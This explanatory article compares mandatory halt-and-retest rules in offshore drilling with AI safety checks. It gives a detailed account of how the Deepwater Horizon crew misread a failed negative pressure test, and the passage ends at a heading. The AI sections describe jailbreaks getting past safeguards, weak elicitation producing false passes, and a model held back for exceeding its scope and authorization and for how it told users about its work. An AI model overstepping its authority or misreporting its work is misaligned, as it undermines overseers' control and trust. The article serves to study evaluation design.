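# Mandatory halt and retest after a failed safety check, in high-risk industries and in AI

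## What is a halt-and-retest rule?

A halt-and-retest rule requires an operator whose equipment or process fails a safety test to stop, correct the cause and pass the test again before resuming. Such rules apply in offshore drilling, nuclear power, mining, rail, drug manufacture and drinking water. Some developers of artificial intelligence have adopted policies for their most capable models that resemble these rules, but they are less similar than they appear, and much of the difficulty is in working out what would count as a retest of such a model.

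The plainest example is the rule for testing a blowout preventer (BOP), a stack of heavy valves on top of an offshore well. If oil or gas starts to force its way up the well, the crew can close the stack, and one set of its rams (the blind shear rams) can cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. In United States waters, the operator must pressure-test this equipment on installing it and then at least every 14 days, or every 30 days for the blind shear rams. Under 30 CFR 250.737(c), *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, if the equipment does not hold the required pressure, "you must correct the problem and retest the affected component(s)". The same sentence appeared in a predecessor section, *What are the BOP pressure tests requirements?* (2003), seven years before the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon misread a different pressure test, on 20 April 2010, and the well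 blew out.

### The elements of the rule

That sentence depends on many other provisions, some elsewhere in 250.737 and some in neighbouring sections of the Code's subpart *Well Operations and Equipment* (2016).

A halt-and-retest rule needs a test with an acceptance criterion, which is a result, fixed in advance, that counts as a pass. For the BOP, the criterion is mostly that each component holds a set pressure for a set time. The crew applies a low pressure, between 250 and 350 pounds per square inch (psi), and then a high one, and the component must hold each for five minutes, as recorded on a chart or digital recorder. For most components, the high pressure must be either the equipment's rated working pressure or 500 psi above the highest surface pressure that the operator calculates for that section of the hole. If the crew overshoots 500 psi while approaching the low-pressure test,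 it must bleed the pressure back to zero and start again, presumably because high pressure can push a leaky seal into place and make it look sound. In some tests, the operator proposes the criteria and the regulator approves them in advance. One example is the negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches whether anything flows in.

On a rig, the operator or its contractors are usually the ones who must declare a failure. The operator's representative on site, a representative of the rig or contractor, and the pump operator sign the pressure charts as correct. Inspectors from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal offshore regulator, may watch the initial tests, but the rule applies whether or not they do. The people reading the gauge are therefore also the people a failure would delay, which is a weakness in the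 rule. The rule for negative pressure tests partly addresses this by requiring the operator to immediately investigate the cause of any indication of failure, such as pressure buildup or fluid flow, before anyone has confirmed that the test failed.

The order to stop comes from nearby provisions, not from 250.737(c) itself, and its scope varies. If the crew observes a problem during BOP testing and cannot promptly resolve it, the operator must suspend operations until BSEE's District Manager, the local official, decides that they may continue. If a BOP control station does not function properly, operations must stop until it does. After a failed pressure test of the casing (the steel pipe that lines the hole), the operator may not resume until it obtains a satisfactory test.

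The duty to correct also varies in strictness. In 250.737(c), the operator must simply "correct the problem". An operator that needs to repair or replace part of the BOP system must first put the well in a safe condition, and then submit a statement in which an independent third party documents the repair. The retest usually covers only the affected components, but once a shear ram has cut pipe, the operator must retrieve and inspect the stack and put all of it through a full pressure test. A second test is a retest only if the operator has made a correction since the first. An operator that repeats a failed test without a correction until it passes, and relies on the pass, is testing into compliance.

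The last element is release authority, the person or body whose decision allows the activity to resume. Under 250.737(c) alone, a good chart is enough for the operator to continue. The District Manager holds the authority for repairs to the BOP and for problems that the crew could not resolve promptly. One provision lets work resume without a retest. If a BOP component that the operator installed beyond the legal minimum fails, the operator may submit an independent report that the failure does not make the BOP unfit, and the District Manager may then approve resumption.

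### Other ways of stopping work

An automatic trip stops a process without anyone having to decide to stop it. On a subsea blowout preventer, for example, the deadman system closes the shear rams if the stack loses both its hydraulic supply and its control signals from the rig. A trip is fast and needs no judgement, but it doesn't require anyone to find out what went wrong. It can also break, so the operator must test the deadman system by setting it off on the seafloor and confirming with a five-minute test at 1,000 psi that the rams have closed.

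A worker's right to stop work rests on judgement alone and does not require a failed test. According to the OSHAcademy training course *Introduction to SEMS II*, all offshore personnel may stop or decline a task, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent risk or danger. Under 30 CFR 250.1930 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), those who receive the call to stop must comply at once. Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger does not exist or has passed. That person must record the decision in writing but does not have to provide a test result.

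A regulator's shutdown order also begins with a finding of danger, but an official makes the finding. The U.S. Code section *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions* requires a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine to order the operator to withdraw people from the affected area. The order stands until an inspector determines that the danger and the conditions or practices that caused it no longer exist.

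A halt-and-retest rule differs from all of these in using the same criterion to stop work and to let it resume. Both the operator and the regulator know that criterion beforehand. This makes the rule harder to dispute when a check fails, but it also makes the rule entirely dependent on the quality of the test.

### False passes and false alarms

A test can pass something unsafe (a false pass) or fail something safe (a false alarm). *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the standard treatment of these errors and calls them false acceptance and false rejection.

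In an invented example, a valve is safe if it loses no more than 10 psi in five minutes. The gauge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard uncertainty of 2 psi, so about two readings in three fall within 2 psi of the true value. Suppose 100 leaky valves actually lose 12 psi and 100 sound ones lose 8. If the acceptance criterion is 10 psi, about 16 of the leaky valves will pass and about 16 of the sound ones will fail. Tightening the criterion to 8 psi lets only about 2 leaky valves pass but fails about 50 sound ones. Loosening it to 12 psi fails only about 2 sound valves but lets about 50 leaky ones pass.

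With the same gauge, changing the criterion can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A more precise gauge reduces both kinds, and if its uncertainty were 1 psi, a criterion of 10 psi would produce about 2 errors of each kind.

Where to set the criterion therefore depends on the consequences of a wrong result, and the OIML guide treats it as a business or policy decision. Its example is a police radar with an uncertainty of 2 per cent on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. Police who want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding must set the threshold at about 107 km/h, so nearly everyone driving at 103 goes unpunished. On a drilling rig, a false alarm wastes rig time, but a false pass can destroy the well and kill the crew, so the sensible criterion is stricter than the true limit. The guide uses the term "decision rule" for the stated method of turning an uncertain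 measurement into a pass or a fail.

The guide's arithmetic applies only to measurements that have already been corrected for every known systematic error. If a gauge always understates the loss by 3 psi, most of the leaky valves will pass, and averaging more readings will only make the wrong result look more certain. Results from tests of AI models also vary from run to run, and they can be wrong in the same direction every time.

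### Three kinds of check on AI models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The European Union's AI Act has a related category of models with "systemic risk", which is aimed at models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under this category, and doubted that the threshold would remain appropriate.

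Three kinds of check help determine whether such a model is safe to use or release, and "failed", "corrected" and "retested" mean different things for each.

| Check | Failed | Corrected | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation: can the model do something dangerous? | The model succeeds at the dangerous task | Usually by adding safeguards around the model | Tests of the safeguards |
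| Behaviour evaluation: does the model do something forbidden, such as deceiving its user or exceeding its authority? | The model does it more than the criterion allows | By changing the model, e.g. with further training | The same evaluation on the changed model, plus any check that the change may have upset |
| Safeguard test: do the protections around the model hold? | A tester gets past them | By repairing or adding protections | New attacks on the repaired protections |

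A model fails a capability evaluation when it shows that it can do something harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* how testers look for the upper limit of a harmful ability before the developer adds safeguards. They may use further training, careful prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Bringing out the most that a model can do is called elicitation, and a weak attempt can give a false pass. The BOP rule guards against the equivalent mistake by fixing the pressure that the crew must apply, but there is no such simple unit for how hard a tester has pushed a model. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some assessments compare the new model with an older one instead of using an absolute limit, e.g. by checking whether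 it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks. This takes less work, but if the older model's clearance was a false pass, the newer model may be wrongly cleared too.

A failure usually leads to a demand for stronger safeguards, as it did with OpenAI's model Astra. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework (a developer's published policy on which results require which protections or a halt). At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In drilling terms, this was an indication of failure, and OpenAI acted before it had a final result by pausing the activities involving Astra that did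 not meet its stricter security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Making the model less capable, instead of strengthening the safeguards, would also have made it less useful to people who find software flaws in order to repair them.

Resuming work while the original test result is still a fail can be consistent with the rule, as drilling shows. An operator calculates the pressure in a reservoir, without changing it, and uses the figure to decide how much pressure the BOP must hold. A capability evaluation is like that calculation, and the safeguard test is like the pressure test on the BOP. Repeating the capability evaluation on an unchanged model would at best confirm the first result. This arrangement depends entirely on the safeguards, so a false pass on their test leaves a dangerous capability open to anyone who finds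 the gap.

Safeguard tests are the closest AI equivalent to the BOP clause. A tester may look for a general weakness, such as a prompt that gets past every protection at once (a jailbreak), or check the protections in one field, such as those meant to stop the model from helping with a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating these tests whenever the developer changes the protections, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system, much as a driller must retest BOP components after repairing a pressure seal. But pressure acts on every leak in a component at once, while an attack tests only one way past the protections. A developer that blocks one attack and reruns it learns little about the others, so a useful retest needs attacks that the repair was not designed to stop.

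Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The EU code of practice requires providers to examine both a model's propensities and its capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In September 2026 OpenAI held back the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization and on how it told users about its work, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Her statement gave no figure for the bar. The halt applied to public release, but a developer can also stop at other stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

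Here the fault is in the model itself, so safeguards alone do not correct it, and the obvious remedy is to train the model differently and run the evaluation again. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into obstacles, and GPT-6.1 Astra had done better than earlier models on laziness. Training that fixes one fault may therefore bring back the other. The BOP clause can limit the retest to the affected component because a mechanic can replace one ram without changing the rest of the stack. Further training, by contrast, can change a model's behavior well beyond the original fault, and a retest limited to that fault could miss the damage.

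## How was a failed test on the Deepwater Horizon read as a pass?

By 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon had finished drilling the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, and its crew was preparing to leave. BP operated the well, and Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the people on it. Another rig would come later to turn Macondo into a producing well, so the crew had to seal it until then, a job called temporary abandonment. The main seal was cement that BP's contractor Halliburton had pumped to the bottom of the well the night before.

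The cement had not sealed the well. The fullest account of how the crew missed this is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential inquiry. The crew ran three kinds of pressure test that day. The well properly passed two of them, but only the remaining one, the negative pressure test, tested the cement at the bottom.

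### How the test works

During drilling, a heavy fluid called mud fills the well, and its weight holds back the oil and gas. To abandon Macondo, the crew had to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level. The pressure at the bottom of a column of fluid, in psi, is about 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its height in feet. The mud weighed about 14.2 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs 8.6, so the swap would reduce the pressure at the bottom of the well by roughly 2,400 psi. The remaining fluid would then be too light to hold back the reservoir, so the cement would have to.

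A negative pressure test creates that condition while the crew can still reverse it. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe until the mud has risen past the BOP into the riser, the wide pipe that leads up to the rig. It then closes the annular preventer, a rubber ring in the BOP that seals around the drill pipe and isolates the well from the weight of the mud above. Next, the crew opens the drill pipe at the rig and lets fluid out until the pressure reads zero. It then either closes the pipe and watches the gauge or leaves a line open and watches for flow.

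A sound well is a closed vessel full of liquid. Liquid barely compresses, so letting out a few barrels brings the pressure to zero, and nothing inside can raise it again. If the pressure climbs or fluid keeps coming out, something is getting in. It might be oil and gas from the reservoir or fluid leaking through the preventer, but in either case the crew has not shown that the cement holds. The experts at the later trial all agreed that, for a test to pass, the pressure must stay at zero once the crew has bled it off, and an open line must not flow, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014).

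### The readings on the drill pipe

The crew pumped a thick fluid called a spacer ahead of the seawater to keep the seawater from contaminating the mud. The spacer weighed 16 pounds per gallon, more than either the seawater or the mud, and all of it was supposed to end up above the BOP. According to BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), the crew pumped enough seawater to put the bottom of the spacer 12 feet above the BOP, but only if the two fluids did not mix. The National Commission thought some of the spacer had probably sunk back through the lighter seawater.

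Just before 5 p.m., the crew stopped the pumps and closed the annular preventer. The drill pipe pressure was 2,325 psi, about 700 psi too high. It should have been roughly 1,600 psi. The difference in weight between about 5,000 feet of mud in the riser and the same height of seawater in the drill pipe would produce about 1,450 psi, and the heavier spacer would add a little more. The excess suggested that spacer was still below the BOP. Nobody in the drill shack, the driller's control cabin, appears to have worked out what the pressure should have been.

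The crew then lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to 1,250 psi to match the kill line, a separate narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. They opened a valve so that both lines led into the well, which the National Commission compares to two straws in the same glass of water. The two pressures should have stayed equal, but the drill pipe's jumped to about 1,400 psi and the kill line's fell to 645 psi.

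At 4:58 p.m., the crew opened the drill pipe to bleed it to zero. The pressure would not go below 260 psi, even though three witnesses remembered 23 to 25 barrels of fluid coming out. When the crew closed the pipe, the pressure climbed back to 1,262 psi. (BP's investigators put these two readings at 273 and 1,250, and several of their other figures differ slightly too.)

That was already a failed test, but at this point something other than bad cement could have explained it. At about 5:10, men on the rig floor shone a flashlight down the riser and saw the fluid level falling. The annular preventer was leaking, and heavy fluid was running down past it into the well. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's installation manager, told the crew to squeeze the preventer tighter. The crew topped up the riser, and the level held. The National Commission estimates that 20 to 25 barrels had leaked, while BP's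 investigators estimate about 50.

So far, this resembles what a halt-and-retest rule would require. The crew had found and corrected a fault, then tested again, although it left the leaked spacer in the well. The retest failed. At about 5:26, the crew bled the drill pipe pressure down to zero, but 15 barrels came out when a sound well would have returned three to five. With the pipe closed, the pressure rebuilt to 773 psi and was probably still rising when the crew bled it off again. Because the preventer was now sealed, the National Commission concludes that only failed cement could explain the result. BP's investigators list no rebuild to 773 psi in their chronology, but they calculated that a sound well would have returned only about 3.5 barrels, and they suspect that oil and gas first entered the well during the 15-barrel bleed.

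Shortly before 6 p.m. Bob Kaluza, one of BP's two well site leaders (the company's representatives on the rig), had the crew release the pressure through the kill line instead. "Let's open the kill line and see what happens," he reportedly said. Witnesses estimated that between three and 15 barrels of water came out, and one said the line was still spurting when the crew closed it. Over the next half-hour or so, the pressure on the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi and stayed there. Later analysis showed that the reservoir would have produced about the same pressure at the surface if there had been no cement at the bottom of the well.

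### The kill line test and the restart

The 1,400 psi did worry people. Kaluza discussed it in the drill shack with Don Vidrine, the well site leader who was about to relieve him, and with several of the Transocean crew, including Jason Anderson, the toolpusher (the drill crew's supervisor), and Dewey Revette, the driller. Vidrine insisted on a new test on the kill line. Some time after 6:40, the crew pumped a little fluid into the line to make sure it was full, then opened it. Less than a barrel came out before the flow stopped. The crew watched the open line for 30 minutes and saw no more flow.

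The pressure on the drill pipe, which led into the same well, stayed at 1,400 psi throughout. At about 7:55 p.m. the well site leaders nevertheless declared the test a success, and the Transocean crew agreed. The crew reopened the annular preventer and went back to replacing mud with seawater. At first, the mud still in the riser and the well was heavy enough to hold back the reservoir, so there was no sign of the mistake. By about 8:52 the remaining mud was no longer heavy enough, and the well began to flow.

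At almost the same moment, Vidrine was on the phone with Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer in Houston. The District Court quotes notes from BP investigators' interview with Hafle that July. According to the notes, Hafle told Vidrine that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line, and suggested that there might be trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve. Vidrine answered that he was fully satisfied and had watched the kill line for 30 minutes without seeing a drip. Hafle did not pursue the matter, although he could have viewed the well's data on his own computer. BP argued at trial that Hafle had not been sure which of the tests Vidrine was describing, but the court thought he should have asked.

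The call ended at 9:02. Six minutes later, the crew stopped the pumps to check whether it could legally discharge the returning fluid into the sea. With the pumps off, the drill pipe pressure should not have increased, but it rose by 246 psi. At 9:14 Vidrine ordered the pumps restarted. Oil and gas did not pass the BOP until about 9:38, according to one of BP's own experts, so for 36 minutes after the call, stopping the pumps and closing the annular preventer would have been enough. The first explosion came at about 9:49, and eleven men died.

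The accounts of the call conflict. The National Commission wrote that Hafle telephoned Vidrine, who may have mentioned the 1,400 psi. According to the interview notes, Vidrine made the call and reported pressure on the drill pipe. BP's published report omits the call and states that investigators found no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the pressure. The District Court called this "patently false" because the investigators knew of the call. They testified that they had left it out because Vidrine had accepted the test before the call took place. The court rejected that explanation and inferred that they had wanted to spare BP further blame.

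### Explaining the failure away

The crew had no written acceptance criterion. The most detailed procedure for the test, written by the drilling-fluids contractor M-I SWACO, gave the volumes of fluid to pump beforehand but did not specify how much should come back or what to do about a strange reading. "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails," Kaluza said afterwards. Neither BP, Transocean nor the industry had a standard procedure, and the federal regulator did not require the test at the time, although it does now. Other BP well site leaders routinely calculated the expected pressures and volumes, but Kaluza and Vidrine did not. Both also described a successful test in terms of flow or no flow, without mentioning pressure, which may be why they gave so much weight to half an hour without flow.

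Investigators disagree about how clear the result was. The US Chemical Safety Board, in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), criticises the way the crew conducted the test because it did not give workers a clear "pass" or "fail". The National Commission insists that the readings "were not ambiguous". The two views can be reconciled. Someone who knew what a sound well should do would have seen a failure by 5:30 p.m. at the latest, but the crew had no agreed figure to compare the readings with, so each one was open to discussion and they could decide that the test had passed. The lack of a written criterion cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the men in the drill shack did recognise that 1,400 psi was strange.

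They accepted a "bladder effect" as the explanation. The theory was that heavy mud in the riser pressed down on the rubber annular preventer, which passed the pressure on to the well below, where it showed up on the drill pipe. Every industry expert the National Commission's investigators asked said no such effect exists. If it did, bleeding the lines would have relieved the pressure, and it would not have climbed back to 1,400 psi. The theory also doesn't explain the kill line reading, because pressure in the well should have reached both the kill line and the drill pipe.

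It is not clear who came up with the idea. Lee Lambert, a BP trainee who was in the drill shack, testified that Anderson had explained the pressure this way, and BP's notes of its interviews with Kaluza and Vidrine match his account. By those accounts, Anderson said it "happens all the time" and Revette said he had seen it before. But all three witnesses worked for BP, and Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to the commission's investigators, so their versions come only from BP's notes. Anderson, Revette and Stephen Curtis, the assistant driller, died in the explosion.

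The National Commission provisionally accepted the BP accounts because they were consistent and it had no evidence against them. The District Court thought it more likely that the theory came from Kaluza. Lambert had testified that when he asked Kaluza whether the effect was possible, Kaluza said it was. Five days after the blowout, Kaluza also emailed BP staff a fuller version of the theory without crediting Anderson. That evidence seems thin to me, since Kaluza may have been elaborating on something he had heard. The court did not think who proposed the theory affected BP's responsibility, because the well site leaders had the final say on the test and should have known better.

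The crew set the drill pipe reading aside as a bladder effect and relied on the kill line test instead. BP's investigators attribute the switch to BP's permit, which specified the kill line. The National Commission doubts that this was the only reason, since the crew had started on the drill pipe anyway, and suspects that Vidrine was also uneasy about the first result. If so, he was sensible to want a second test, but the crew had corrected nothing since the last failed test on the drill pipe. Relying on the kill line's pass was therefore testing into compliance, even if nobody intended it. The District Court found that the Transocean crew had taken the test seriously and tried to resolve the anomalies.

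A pass on one line also could not cancel a failure on the other. Calvin Barnhill, a drilling expert testifying for Transocean, told the court that in baseball a tie goes to the runner, but here "the tie goes to the failed test," meaning that an inconclusive result counts as a failure. Under his rule, the crew should have stopped as soon as the two gauges disagreed and gone on only once it knew why.

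Nobody outside the drill shack had to agree before work resumed. BP did not require its well site leaders to get approval from shore, and they do not appear to have called anyone there before declaring the test a success. The Transocean crew had the authority to stop the job, but it had also accepted the bladder effect as the explanation. The National Commission believes that the group reached its decision together, and that the wish for consensus probably obscured who was responsible for what. In its view, they began by assuming the cement was good, and kept testing and proposing explanations until they had convinced themselves that it was.

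The kill line's reading was a false pass, and the main suspected cause is the leaked spacer. BP had made the spacer from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, and M-I SWACO had warned that it could congeal in narrow passages. BP used 454 barrels of it, when about 200 is normally enough. The National Commission and the District Court both found that BP used the leftovers to avoid shipping them ashore as hazardous waste, because it believed it could legally dump them at sea once they had been through the well.

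The court found that this material had probably clogged the kill line. BP's investigators also considered a clog, but noted that responders who cut the line that May found no blockage, either at the cut or when they pumped through it. The investigators thought the crew might have left a valve closed instead. The National Commission adds leftover mud and solidified gas hydrates to the possible causes, and doubts that anyone will ever know which it was. The crew could have dealt with the spacer, at least, by opening the annular preventer, pumping in more seawater until all the spacer was above the BOP, and starting the test again.

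## What must an offshore driller do now after a failed pressure test?

In US waters, an operator that confirms a failed negative pressure test must correct the problem, tell the regulator's District Manager immediately, and get approval before testing again. In April 2010, no US rule expressly required the test or a particular response to a failure. The present rule would have changed much on the Deepwater Horizon, but it still lets the operator decide whether a bad reading is a failure, and the men in the drill shack got that decision wrong.

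### From the blowout to the present rule

Five weeks after the blowout, the Secretary of the Interior sent the President a report recommending new safety measures. The offshore regulator, then called the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), turned several of them into an emergency rule that took effect on 14 October 2010. BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) required a negative pressure test on the deeper strings of casing in every well, regardless of water depth or the BOP's location. BOEMRE estimated that the test would take several hours per well and cost operators $45.1 million a year.

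The public could comment only after the rule was in force. BSEE, which took over the safety work in 2011, received 38 comments, 21 of them from the oil and gas industry. It replied to them in a final rule in August 2012 (BSEE, 2012). Some commenters thought the test unnecessary on wells with the BOP at the surface, where a crew can replace heavy fluid with light under controlled conditions and without the risk of gas entering a riser. Others warned that testing straight after installation could damage fresh cement. They also objected that crews would have to handle extra pipe and equipment to test parts of the well that might never be exposed to negative pressure.

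BSEE accepted much of this and limited the test to wells with a subsea BOP or a mudline suspension system, which supports the casing at the seabed. The District Manager may still order the test on other wells.

Some commenters wanted the regulator, BSEE, to set more specific acceptance criteria. One argued that the operator must establish what a normal test looks like, so that the crew is "in no doubt as to what to look for". Another asked for a standard magnitude and duration. BSEE set the magnitude by requiring the test to match the pressure expected once the crew disconnects the BOP, but it set no standard duration and left operators to propose their own criteria for approval. It also added examples to the rule of what counts as an indication of failure.

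In 2016 BSEE gathered its well control rules into a new subpart and moved the negative pressure test from 30 CFR 250.423(c) to 250.721(g). The Code of Federal Regulations, as of 10 July 2026, lists no amendment to 250.721 since then, although it lists a 2019 amendment to the section just before it. The main revisions of 2019 and 2023 therefore did not change the test. The 2019 rule loosened other well control requirements. In 2023 BSEE tightened some of them again, for example by requiring that a BOP always be able to close and seal the well against its maximum anticipated surface pressure. Insurance Journal (2023) described the result as a revision of the 2019 changes, not a complete reversal.

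A February 2026 proposal would relax the 2023 rule, but it would not change the pressure test either. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating the failure of a BOP component. They would also keep their independent inspectors' qualifications on file instead of submitting them. BSEE estimated that the changes would save the whole industry about $434,000 over ten years. The agency does not appear to have finalised the proposal.

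BSEE did finalise a different rule in June 2026. *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds 23 industry standards to the regulations and updates 40 more. Most concern measuring oil and gas. The nine safety standards cover integrity management, offshore structures, bolting and metallurgy, and well workover (repair work on an existing well).

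### The steps in 250.721(g)

When an operator applies for a permit to drill or modify a well, it submits its test procedures and criteria for approval. It needs approval again to change either.

Before the test, the operator must have two barriers in place. On the final string of casing, the crew tests after setting the second barrier just above the shoe track, the short section at the bottom of the casing where cement normally remains. BSEE clarified in 2012 that a pair of float valves (one-way valves near the bottom of the casing) does not count as a mechanical barrier. The second barrier makes the well safer, but if it holds, the well may pass the test even though the cement beneath it is bad.

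The crew must also test before unlatching the BOP, and the test must cover at least the components that will be exposed to the lower pressure once the BOP is removed.

If a pressure test shows any sign of failure, the operator must investigate immediately. If the investigation confirms a failure, the operator must correct the problem and immediately notify the District Manager. Before retesting, it must submit a description of the correction and get the District Manager's approval. It must document every result, make the records available on request, and include the successful test in its final report on the well.

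This is stricter than the clause for blowout preventers, under which a crew can often correct a leak and retest without asking anyone. It also makes it harder to keep repeating a test until it passes, because the operator must describe what it has corrected. But the District Manager's approval covers only the retest. If the well then passes, paragraph (g) does not require a further decision before work resumes, so in practice whoever reads the gauges still decides whether to restart.

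### Where the rules are stricter, and where they only look it

Under paragraph (f) of the same section, the driller may not resume work until the casing passes its pressure test. The crew raises the pressure inside the casing, and the casing fails if that pressure falls by more than 10 per cent in 30 minutes. A casing that starts at 5,000 psi must therefore still hold at least 4,500 psi at the end.

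After such a pressure drop, or any other sign of a leak, the operator must send the District Manager its plans to re-cement the well, repair the casing or add more casing. A professional engineer must certify the plans, and the District Manager must approve them. The engineer can be a company employee, which BSEE confirmed in 2012 for a similar certificate covering well designs.

The important difference is that under paragraph (f), unlike (g), an indication is enough to bring in the District Manager, without the operator first deciding that it was genuine. Paragraph (g) also does not expressly ban resuming work. A regulator could argue that the ban in (f) covers negative tests too, since it refers simply to a "pressure test". But the 10 per cent limit in (f) fits only a test that fails when pressure falls, while a negative test fails when pressure rises.

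Section 250.427(b) also appears to order a halt. It concerns the safe drilling margin, the gap between the drilling mud's pressure and the pressure at which the surrounding rock would fracture. To measure the rock's strength, the crew drills 10 to 50 feet of new hole below the casing and runs a pressure integrity test there. If the operator later cannot maintain the margin, it must suspend drilling and get the District Manager's approval for its proposed remedy.

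The operator's only alternative, under eCFR's *What are the requirements for pressure integrity tests?* (June 2026 text), is to notify the District Manager and follow the American Petroleum Institute bulletin *Drilling Ahead Safely with Lost Circulation in the Gulf of Mexico*, "if appropriate". Lost circulation is the escape of mud into the rock. The operator must then submit a revised permit documenting what it did. BSEE incorporated the bulletin into 250.427(b) in 2019, according to NIST's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019), an entry in a federal standards database.

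Environmental groups sued over the 2019 revision that June. They argued in part that BSEE had not given the public adequate notice of the bulletin, according to *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a tracker kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The 2023 revision kept the option, so an operator that loses its safe margin may be able to go on drilling if the bulletin's method suits the situation.

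### The present rule applied to Macondo

If 250.721(g) had applied on 20 April 2010, BP would have needed approved criteria for a successful test before the test began. Their usefulness would have depended on what BP proposed. Both well site leaders considered a test successful if there was no flow, and the well would have met a criterion of no flow from the kill line for 30 minutes. BP's permit had specified the kill line, so approving the procedure would not have ruled out the final test either. The regulator might also have insisted on a pressure limit for the drill pipe, but the rule does not require it to.

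The duty to investigate does not depend on the operator's criteria. Pressure buildup is a sign of failure in any negative test, and the drill pipe pressure built up repeatedly that afternoon. The 1,400 psi on the drill pipe would have required an immediate investigation even though no fluid flowed from the kill line.

BP might have had to contact the regulator even earlier, when the crew tightened the leaking annular preventer. The rule refers to a failure "during the negative pressure test", which seems to cover a leaking preventer as well as bad cement. If so, BP would have had to notify the District Manager and wait for approval before the second attempt. When that attempt failed with the preventer sealed, BP would have had no new correction to describe, and so no proper basis for moving on to the kill line.

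All of this assumes that BP would have recognised a failure. The men in the drill shack looked for a cause of the 1,400 psi and settled on the bladder effect. The rule does not specify who must investigate or how much evidence they need to dismiss an indication of failure. The operator also does not have to notify the District Manager until its investigation confirms a failure, so a crew that talks itself into a harmless explanation may conclude that it has nothing to report. BSEE could later argue that the crew's discussion was not a real investigation, but by then it might be too late. At Macondo, less than two hours passed between the declaration of success and the first explosion.

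Another difficulty is that the text requires a test before the crew unlatches the BOP, but the Macondo well began to flow while the BOP was still attached, because the crew was replacing heavy mud with seawater. In a 2012 reply about liners (casing that hangs from the string above it), BSEE wrote that the test must come before the crew removes the heavy fluid. Section 250.720(b) now also requires the District Manager's approval for removing that fluid. The operator must submit detailed procedures for the barriers, for testing them, and for monitoring the fluid going into and out of the well. These procedures could have given the Macondo crew another reason to question the extra barrels that came back.

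The two-barrier requirement would probably have helped most, because a sound barrier above the failed cement would have kept oil and gas from reaching the rig through the casing even if the crew misread the test.

BSEE has been less willing to trust operators on other questions. In 2012 a commenter objected to independent checks on whether a BOP's rams could cut the drill pipe, arguing that prudent operators already did the calculations. BSEE replied that the checks would ensure that "everyone will perform the calculations, not just prudent operators". The same reasoning supports an independent reading of a negative pressure test, at least when two gauges disagree. A smaller change would be to require the operator to contact the District Manager at the first indication of failure, the trigger used in paragraph (f). Operators would then halt more often for harmless causes, and the regulator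 would need someone ready to judge a pressure reading at any hour.

### Waivers and the regulator's independence

An operator may also seek approval for alternative procedures or equipment under 250.701, or apply for a departure from these requirements under 250.702 if it justifies the need. BSEE pointed to both options in 2012 when commenters complained that some requirements might be infeasible.

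Operators appear to have used such exceptions widely. Harvard EELP notes that the 2019 revision followed reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 well control rule. That number covers the whole rule, so it does not show how many waivers, if any, concerned the negative pressure test. Waiving a minor reporting duty would also matter much less than allowing an operator to skip the test.

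On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* ordered BSEE, which grants these approvals, to merge with the bureau that leases the seabed to oil companies. Existing regulations stay in force, and BSEE's staff keep their authority during the transition. The government had separated regulation from leasing after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, partly because the old agency both regulated drilling and collected revenue from it. Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses a key reform.

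The Department of the Interior answers that revenue collection will remain in a separate office, and that the disaster's root causes were mainly companies' operational failures, not how the government had organised its regulator. The second point fairly describes what went wrong in the drill shack, where no federal official had to approve the test result. But the rules written since then depend much more on officials' approval, so pressure on those officials to keep drilling moving could do more harm now than in 2010.

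## How do nuclear, mining and rail rules order a halt?

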